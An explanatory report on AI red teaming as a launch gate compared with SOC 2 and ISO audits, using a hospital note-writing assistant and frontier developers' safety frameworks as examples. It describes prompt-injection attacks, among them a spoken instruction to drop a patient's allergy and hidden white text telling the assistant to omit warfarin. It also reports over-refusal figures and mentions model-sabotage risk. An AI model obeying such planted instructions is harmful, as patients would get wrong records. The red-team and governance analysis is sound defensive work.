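# Red-Team Findings as Release Gates for AI, and What SOC 2 and ISO Audits Add

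## What red teaming, release gates and compliance audits are

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or insecurely. Companies that build AI models and products do much of this testing before launch, then decide whether the findings should stop, delay or limit the launch. A release gate is the point where they make that decision. The product is released only if it meets stated conditions or a person with authority approves it.

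Hospitals, banks and government departments that buy AI products are rarely present when the supplier decides whether a product is ready for release. They ask their suppliers for documents from outside auditors, chiefly a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on how a service provider manages security and related matters) and certificates for two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI. The same procurement file can contain red-team results and audit reports, although they are evidence about different things.

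### A hospital buys a note-writing assistant

A hospital might want an AI assistant to write its clinical notes. A doctor records the consultation on a phone, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor corrects before it enters the patient's record. Hospitals already buy such products in large numbers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 health systems that have signed enterprise AI deals in 2026* (2026), Ardent Health, a Nashville hospital group, finished rolling one out across its medical groups in April, after a pilot in 17 specialties cut documentation time by 45%.

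In this example, a small vendor sells the assistant. The vendor built the app, the note templates and the link to the hospital's records, but it did not train the language model. It rents the model from a large developer and sends each transcript to that developer over the internet.

The developer releases the model first, to thousands of businesses whose purposes it cannot list in advance, so its testers concentrate on dangers that any user might cause, such as getting help with a weapon or malware. The vendor releases the note-writing product some months later, and the concerns are then more clinical. Something a patient says might change the note in a way the doctor would miss, or a user at one clinic might be able to pull up another clinic's transcripts. The developer's tests could not have settled either point, because the product did not yet exist. For this reason, the Frontier Model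 Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, recommends in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that companies test safeguards again whenever they add a tool to a model or build the model into a broader system.

The hospital decides only whether to buy, and it has less evidence than the developer or the vendor. The developer has the fullest record of how its model fails, and it publishes some of that record in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers now commonly publish system cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. Any other evidence the hospital gets depends on what the vendor has and is willing to share.

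| Evidence | Who produces it | What the vendor sees | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team findings on the model | The developer and any outside testers it hires | The selection in the system card | The same selection |
| Red-team findings on the note-writing product | The vendor, if it does the testing at all | Everything | Whatever the vendor agrees to share |
| SOC 2 report on the vendor | An independent accounting firm | The full report | The full report, on restricted terms |
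| ISO certificates of the vendor | A certification body | The certificate and the auditors' results | The certificate, and some supporting detail on request |

Frost, Collier and colleagues write in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring Value of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that cognitive bias, unvalidated marketing claims and a lack of real-world testing often undermine hospitals' choice of an ambient AI vendor. To address this, they used a structured evaluation in several phases at McLeod Health, a multi-hospital system. Pilots of this sort are good at showing whether doctors save time and keep using the product. Ardent's 45% is this kind of figure, and it doesn't show what happens when somebody attacks the assistant.

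### Red teaming and the tests that resemble it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from computer security. It reached a wider public in 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models.

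Official definitions of AI red teaming agree that it is a search for flaws, but they differ on details such as who must carry it out. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from a second US agency, includes harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse among those flaws. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, reserves the term for evaluation by a third party, which would leave out the in-house teams that do much of the testing. Meanwhile, usage has broadened. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated attack suites so close to ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of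 test questions) that it is hard to tell where red teaming stops. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began work on a shared specification in April 2025, and ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, lists definitions first in its scope. Until there is an agreed definition, it is sensible to use the term for any deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, whether the attacker is an employee, an outsider or a program.

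A red teamer testing the note-writing assistant might play a patient who mentions her penicillin allergy and later says that the note-taking software should record no allergies. If the draft note omits the allergy, the attack has worked, because the model has treated a patient's remark as an instruction. The red teamer then repeats the attack with different wordings and accents, and at different points in the consultation. If 14 of 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, is 7%.

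Testers look for different failures if the assistant can act as well as write. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming a language model, where testers look for harmful text, from red-teaming an agent, where they look for a harmful action that may take several turns, tools or sessions to bring about. An assistant that can also order blood tests or renew prescriptions would need the second kind of testing, because someone might plant a sentence at one appointment that triggers an order at the next.

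Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone is trying to misuse it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the best-known form, in which evaluators look for abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping with biological weapons or automating serious cyberattacks. They may compare the model's scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe enough to release. They may also check whether the model supplies a skill that experts consider the main obstacle for an attacker. The most demanding method is a trial in which some novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with the model and others attempt it without, and evaluators measure the difference. Evaluators usually look for the upper limit of a capability before the developer adds safeguards, whereas a red team often attacks the system with its safeguards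 on.

Red teaming and capability evaluation overlap. The Frontier Model Forum counts expert red teaming among the methods of capability assessment, though red teaming usually differs from the other methods in that the testers imitate an adversary. In the hospital's case, measuring how accurately the assistant summarises a cardiology appointment is capability evaluation, while the penicillin allergy test is red teaming.

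Penetration testing is older than either and has a different target. In the most concrete of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. A penetration tester working on the hospital's purchase would try to break into the server where the vendor stores the recordings, rather than test how the model behaves. An AI product needs both kinds of attack, and a vendor who says "we were red-teamed" may have had only one. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, written at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, after the DEF CON event, objected that AI red teaming had come to mean mostly clever prompting, which neglects the theft of models and of the data they can reach.

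### From a finding to a launch decision

A finding is a documented failure from red teaming, with the steps that produced it and a severity rating. The allergy attack becomes a finding when the tester records the wording, the model version, the 14 successes in 200 attempts and a rating such as "high". Majumdar and colleagues want every finding tracked, ranked by risk, fixed and tested again in case the fix broke something else. They argue that without these steps, red teaming is only for show. They also accept that an organisation need not fix every finding.

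Someone therefore has to decide which findings are serious enough to delay a launch. One way is to set a threshold in advance, meaning a level of capability or risk that triggers a required response. Several large developers have published thresholds for the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. The vendor could set a more modest one, such as not launching while any attack removes an allergy from the note more than once in 100 attempts.

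The product fails at 7%, so the vendor adds safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running a second program that screens for misuse, or restricting who has access. Here the vendor might filter out sentences in the transcript that look like instructions to software, and show the doctor a warning whenever the draft conflicts with the allergies on file. The red team tries again and succeeds once in 200 attempts, so the product now meets the threshold.

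It still carries residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* entry defines as the portion left after security measures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on the written safety arguments that high-hazard industries use, assigns the next step to a "risk owner", who either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. At a large AI developer, the risk owner may be an executive or an internal panel. At a vendor with thirty staff, it may well be the person also trying to close the sale to the hospital. Nobody outside routinely checks that choice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

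A release gate can work in two ways. If the vendor has promised to follow its threshold, the test result determines whether the product launches. If the gate is an approval, the result is advice to the person who signs, who may launch at 7% with a warning on the screen, launch in only two clinics, or wait.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Auditors, by contrast, examine a vendor's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to manage risks, such as requiring two people to approve every software release or encrypting stored recordings. Every audit also has a scope, which is the set of systems, services, locations and dates it covers. A vendor can have a good report whose scope leaves out the product the hospital is buying.

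The results take different legal forms. In an attestation, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a statement that a company's management has made about its controls. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. For the two ISO/IEC standards here, a certification body confirms that an organisation's management system meets the standard. ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations itself. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. It is optional, and a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable, but a hospital can check for it in a few minutes.

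SOC 2 is an accountant's attestation about a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, published by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains that there is no such thing as the "SOC 2 certification" vendors like to advertise, and that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. A type 2 report, the fuller version, covers a period of time. It contains a description of the system, management's assertion, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison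 of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Only readers who know enough about the system may use the report, and they can include prospective customers. The vendor may also exclude, or "carve out", its suppliers' controls from the examination. For the note-writing assistant, the excluded supplier could be the developer whose model writes the notes.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Certification is voluntary, and tens of thousands of organisations hold it. According to ISO (2022), the certificate means that an organisation "has put in place a system to manage risks" to the security of its data. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. The certificate gives little detail about which of them a company uses. That information is in a separate statement of applicability,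 which companies may keep confidential. IBM's *ISO 27001* page offers the cloud certificates to anyone, but IBM treats the statements as confidential and supplies them on request.

ISO/IEC 42001, published on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023), applies the same approach to AI. It is the first international standard for an AI management system. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so the developer, the vendor and the hospital could each hold a certificate. An organisation that adopts it has to identify, assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems throughout their life. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) calls it a certifiable framework "within which AI products can be developed". The certificate covers the framework, so developing a product within it does not make the product certified.

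### Testing a system and auditing an organisation

The main difference is that red teamers attack a system and record how it behaves, while the auditors behind these three documents examine an organisation to establish whether it has the controls it describes and follows them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* makes a similar distinction between testing, which determines the characteristics of an object, as a blood test does, and certification, which gives assurance that something meets stated requirements.

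If the vendor has a control that requires the medical director to review all red-team findings before each release, an auditor might ask for the records of six releases and find six signed reviews. The control worked, even if the sixth review reads "allergy attack succeeds 7% of the time, risk accepted", because the auditor is checking that the review took place and isn't asked to repeat the attack or overrule the director. Conversely, a red team may fail to get a single harmful note out of the assistant at a company where former employees can still log in to the store of recordings.

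So a hospital would like both kinds of evidence, but people who work on AI safety, security and procurement disagree about how far to rely on either. Some want developers and vendors to set limits before testing and hold back any product that exceeds them, even if the sales team has promised it to customers. Others think findings are too uneven for a binding rule, and that a responsible person should weigh each one against the safeguards, the users and the downsides of waiting. People also disagree about how much an audit report shows about an AI product, since the auditor may have carefully examined the company's passwords, approvals and staff training without testing the notes the assistant writes.

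## The case for launch limits fixed before testing

People who favour binding gates want limits set before testing because vendors are under pressure to launch by the time red-team results arrive. The vendor of the note-writing assistant has probably given the hospital a start date by then, and every month of delay costs the vendor money. Anyone who sets a limit at that point already knows the results and can usually find a reason to tolerate a 7% attack success rate. A limit of one success in 100 attempts is harder to dismiss if it was written down months earlier by people who didn't know how the product would perform. The vendor can still launch at 7%, but only by breaking its own rule.

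A published limit also gives outsiders something to check. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months. A year later, in a review on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. If it had promised only to test "regularly", nobody could have called the tests late.

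Fixing limits before testing also gives a developer time to prepare safeguards. Filters against misuse and defences against theft can take months to build, so a developer that waits for an alarming result will have none ready. If it has already announced that a model able to help with biological weapons can't launch without certain safeguards, its engineers know what to build and can start early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the pressure such commitments put on the company's own teams as a past success.

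In October 2023, days before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The paper advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each would require, and be ready to pause if they could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic had published the first version of its policy the month before. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

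### From a named harm to a signed decision

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out the whole procedure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR does not claim that a company following it would be safe enough.

The developer first names the harms it wants to prevent. The template always covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each harm, the developer then describes a capability that would make it much more likely. In the August 2025 text, METR sets the threshold for cyberattacks at a model that can solve hacking challenges half the time when they would take a median human expert eight hours. For biological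 and chemical weapons, the threshold is expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.

Nobody can test the weapons threshold directly, so METR compares a model's biology test scores with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores has reached the threshold unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, suggests otherwise. The developer must also always have at least one level defined beyond what its models can currently do.

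Testing only just before launch would miss dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of an unreleased model. In the November 2025 text, METR schedules quick tests each time "effective compute" doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the developer gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. METR schedules a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models on the market, usually every six months after that.

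The tests have to draw out the model's full ability. A determined attacker will give the model good tools, careful instructions and many attempts, and evaluators who do less may record a low score for a dangerous model. In its first-year review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, or had not prompted it to reason step by step.

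Even careful tests can underestimate a model, so the developer adds a safety margin and acts before the measured score reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is completing eight-hour hacking challenges, the developer might require safeguards once a model can complete four-hour ones. METR ties the size of the margin to the uncertainty of the tests but gives no general figure. Anthropic previously used a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

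If the result is below the threshold even with the margin added, the developer may proceed. Otherwise, the developer needs the safeguards listed for that level. For biological weapons, before the developer builds a model that capable, METR wants it to have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. Before release, the developer must also check the identity of users who want advanced help with biology, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

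Red teamers then attack those safeguards. To meet METR's standard for biological weapons, the safeguards must withstand thousands of hours of red teaming without anyone finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets past them whatever the question. METR requires less for cyberattacks, only a "best effort" at refusals and filters. The likely reason, given in an earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, is that many requests about hacking have legitimate uses.

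Finally, the developer records the results, its reasoning and who is responsible for the decision. When a model can greatly speed up AI research, for instance, METR would require both a governance board and a third-party organisation to approve the argument that the model is safe to use inside the company. For other high-stakes decisions, the earlier version of METR's template required independent verification, but the August 2025 summary says only that independent assessment "may inform" them.

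### What three developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use some form of this procedure. They differ most in what would make them stop.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards blocks release; "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too | A "critical capability level" without an approved safety case blocks general release |
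| Red-team result that counts as passing | No fixed score | No fixed score; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No fixed score; the safety case must be adequate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and an outside trust in some cases | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Main exception | The hold can end if Anthropic loses its lead | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | Some measures may depend on other developers adopting them |

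Anthropic's promise to hold back a model is now the narrowest of the three. In version 3.4 of its policy, still listed as current on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, including classifiers that screen for misuse, access controls and continual red teaming. It recommends that all developers be able to make a strong case that their safeguards are hard to get around. It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

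Anthropic's firm promise to delay covers only what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors can all make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Otherwise, a pause is optional, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

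The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes the final decision with the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to appoint directors, must also approve if their reasoning depends heavily on the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same risk.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also describes a standard for the company's red team, which is to find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. This is a useful test of the red team, but it doesn't settle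 how many successful attacks should stop a launch.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI as saying that a High model needs safeguards before deployment and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership.

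OpenAI has since had to apply the upper limit. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It then announced tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning, which added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could, with suitable tools and access, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

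Supporters of fixed limits can fairly point to this episode, because a threshold from April 2025 helped bring about expensive safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites another cause, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level. Once a model reaches that level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Red-team results form part of the evidence, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The September 2025 version of these rules extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research, and added a critical capability level for harmful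 manipulation.

### Vague and arbitrary thresholds

The exact limit matters less than whether a company sets it before knowing which of its products will exceed it. Critics of fixed limits ask why the line should fall at eight-hour hacking challenges when six or twelve hours would be as easy to defend, and supporters can accept that the number is somewhat arbitrary. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also somewhat arbitrary, but drivers still benefit from knowing it before they set off.

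Vagueness is a bigger problem, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled pace would fit two years of growth into one and produce 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Even with these figures, someone has to estimate the normal rate and decide how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

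The usual reply is that a developer in doubt should act as if the model has crossed the line. The developers of the three models that METR cites took this approach to biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI started from the same principle with Astra. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which has to install safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

The approach works only if the developer is willing to apply it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest models had crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which served part of the threshold's purpose without triggering its full requirements.

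The pass mark for safeguards is even vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". None of the three developers names an attack success rate that would block a launch. The imaginary vendor's limit of one success in 100 attempts is more exact than anything they have promised about red-team results.

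The vendor has an easier job because it can test one well-defined failure in one product, while a large developer faces attackers who keep changing their methods. In 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its capability tests in advance, arguing similarly that predefined tests may miss emerging risks. That argument is reasonable, but the change loses some of the benefit of binding gates, because when experts decide after the tests whether the safeguards are good enough, commercial pressure can affect that decision too.

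### Limits that their authors can rewrite

A company under pressure can also change the rule. The first Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

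Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February 2026. It explained that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace, and that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning may well be right, but it is a serious problem for the case for fixed limits, because a binding limit is supposed to hold even when it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise before it was in that position.

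Smaller revisions in 2025 and 2026 both tightened and loosened Anthropic's commitments. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each new danger level by the time its models reached the level below. In May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that the model would have to meet. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would have little effect on that danger.

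In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it removes material from the public versions. The same update narrowed guaranteed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

OpenAI made its largest change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The first part is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before them. The exception for rivals does loosen the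 limits, although OpenAI promises in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, a decision Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues for considerably tighter rules that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model.

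Defenders of published limits answer that companies at least rewrite them in public. Anthropic posts its old versions with the changes marked, so anyone can see which promises it dropped and when. An informal standard can weaken without leaving such a record. The record is an advantage, but it discourages a company from weakening its limits only if the company expects customers, employees or regulators to object. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

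A more promising reply is to stop individual companies from rewriting their own limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation on risk assessment, outside testing and the speed of AI development. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, though Anthropic has delayed training its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to adopt shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to stop, but they wouldn't by themselves make the limits clearer. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a developer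 must do to pass it.

The hospital and its vendor could write the limit of one success in 100 attempts, and the test that measures it, into the purchase contract without waiting for the industry to agree. The vendor would then need the hospital's consent to change the limit or the test.

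## The case for weighing red-team findings case by case

A limit of one success in 100 attempts suits the allergy attack because a tester can read each note and count the missing allergies. Many findings are harder to count. A red teamer might report that the assistant makes tentative diagnoses sound settled, or that it describes pain more sceptically when the patient is a woman. Two experienced doctors could disagree about how serious either problem is, and a number chosen months earlier would not help them. Such problems are one reason some people prefer to decide case by case.

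Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* why harmful content is harder to grade than a security flaw. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge its severity. When a language model gives a harmful answer, they may not know why the prompt worked, how often it would work again or which other prompts would also work. They may not even agree that the answer is harmful. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its public guide to AI vulnerabilities. It rates security flaws on a scale up to "Critical", but gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate.

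Even when testers can count failures, the count can mislead. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) gave 13 language models medical questions, with malicious instructions planted either in the question or in an accompanying reference document. Another AI model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. When the instructions were in a document, Qwen-2.5-32B gave at least moderately harmful answers in 59.4% of cases, but severely harmful ones in only 1.6%. A 5% limit on failures would block the model if moderately harmful answers counted, but not if only severely harmful ones did. The exact figures are uncertain, because alternative AI graders agreed with the original grader on severe harm in only 75% to 78.5% of the document cases. Still, many of the models showed a large gap between the two rates.

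A rule that allowed no successful attacks would keep every product off the market. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that developers should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

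Safeguards and delays have drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who keep patching new attacks can end up with a model that declines legitimate medical questions. When Lee and colleagues combined several defences, the medical model Meditron-70B wrongly refused 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16.0%, while Qwen-2.5-72B refused at most 3.8% under any of the defences. The same fix can therefore cause many more wrongful refusals in one product than in another. While the hospital waits for a better assistant, its doctors keep typing their own notes. A fixed limit takes account of these drawbacks only if the people who wrote it foresaw them.

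### The same model in different products

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same language model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and that its mistakes would matter far more with patient records. A flaw can also do more harm when the model has access to tools and data. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could use a specially written email to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything.

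In model-level red teaming, testers send prompts straight to the model. In system-level red teaming, they attack the whole product, including its filters, databases, document readers and users. Majumdar and colleagues would extend system-level red teaming over the product's entire life, from the first discussion of whether it needs AI to the deletion of its data when it is retired. They also want the two kinds of testers to share results, so that system testers re-examine the product when model testers find a weakness, and model testers design their tests around how people use the product.

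Microsoft's testers had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, and several found problems that model-level testing would miss. In one, they used prompts in less common languages to discover a product's internal functions, then planted instructions that made the product write a script to run those functions and extract private user data. In another, they found that an attacker could reach the company's internal resources by uploading a malicious file to an outdated video-processing component, so the product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. Model-level testing can also overstate a risk, because an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product. The note-writing vendor should therefore treat a finding in the developer's system card as a reason to run its own test, and decide how much the finding matters when it has the result.

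Much of the remaining advice from Bullwinkel and colleagues is about where to spend effort. They start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They try simple attacks first because these often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Automated tools let them test more widely and estimate how often a failure occurs, but they still rely on experts in fields such as medicine, where AI graders are less reliable. They also imitate ordinary users, because they think harmful content is probably worse when someone encounters it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it.

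At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Several rounds of attack and repair may follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that this work will never be complete, which makes it hard to say in advance how many rounds are enough.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that depends on judgement from the start. OpenAI's staff look at a model's expected abilities, past problems and likely uses, ask who might cause harm, to whom and how, and then recruit people who can investigate those questions. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they included misinformation and bias. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, locations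 and backgrounds, and lets testers add their own concerns. A vendor that copied this method might hire a doctor, a pharmacist, a security tester and a medical secretary who knows how letters reach the hospital.

The timing of access affects what the testers can find. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that a developer might give them.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
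| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early abilities and dangers | It can be hard to use and differs from the product that will launch |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and what later training has added | It still differs from the product that will launch |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | How well many of the product's defences work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
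| After release | How the complete product behaves | The public already has access |

Testers usually record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, and a risk rating with the reason for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, whether to write one. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. Such findings are perhaps the best argument for weighing each case individually, because nobody can set a limit in advance for a failure they haven't anticipated.

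OpenAI also turns findings into tests it can easily repeat. DALL-E 3's testers found ways to obtain sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images likely to mislead. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from theirs. A language model passes users' requests to DALL-E 3, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that model refused or sufficiently rewrote forbidden requests.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of red teaming is expensive and can distress the testers. Results also go out of date as the product changes, and as a model becomes more expert, fewer people can judge its answers.

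### One finding, from report to decision

Suppose the note-writing assistant can also read letters from other clinics, so that its draft includes the patient's history. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies imported notes and outside documents as a possible route for prompt injection. A red teamer takes a cardiologist's letter about a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, and adds instructions in white type on the white page. The instructions, written to look like the hospital's style guide, are to write a brief, reassuring summary without listing any medicines. The doctor sees an ordinary letter, but the assistant reads the hidden text and leaves the warfarin out of its draft.

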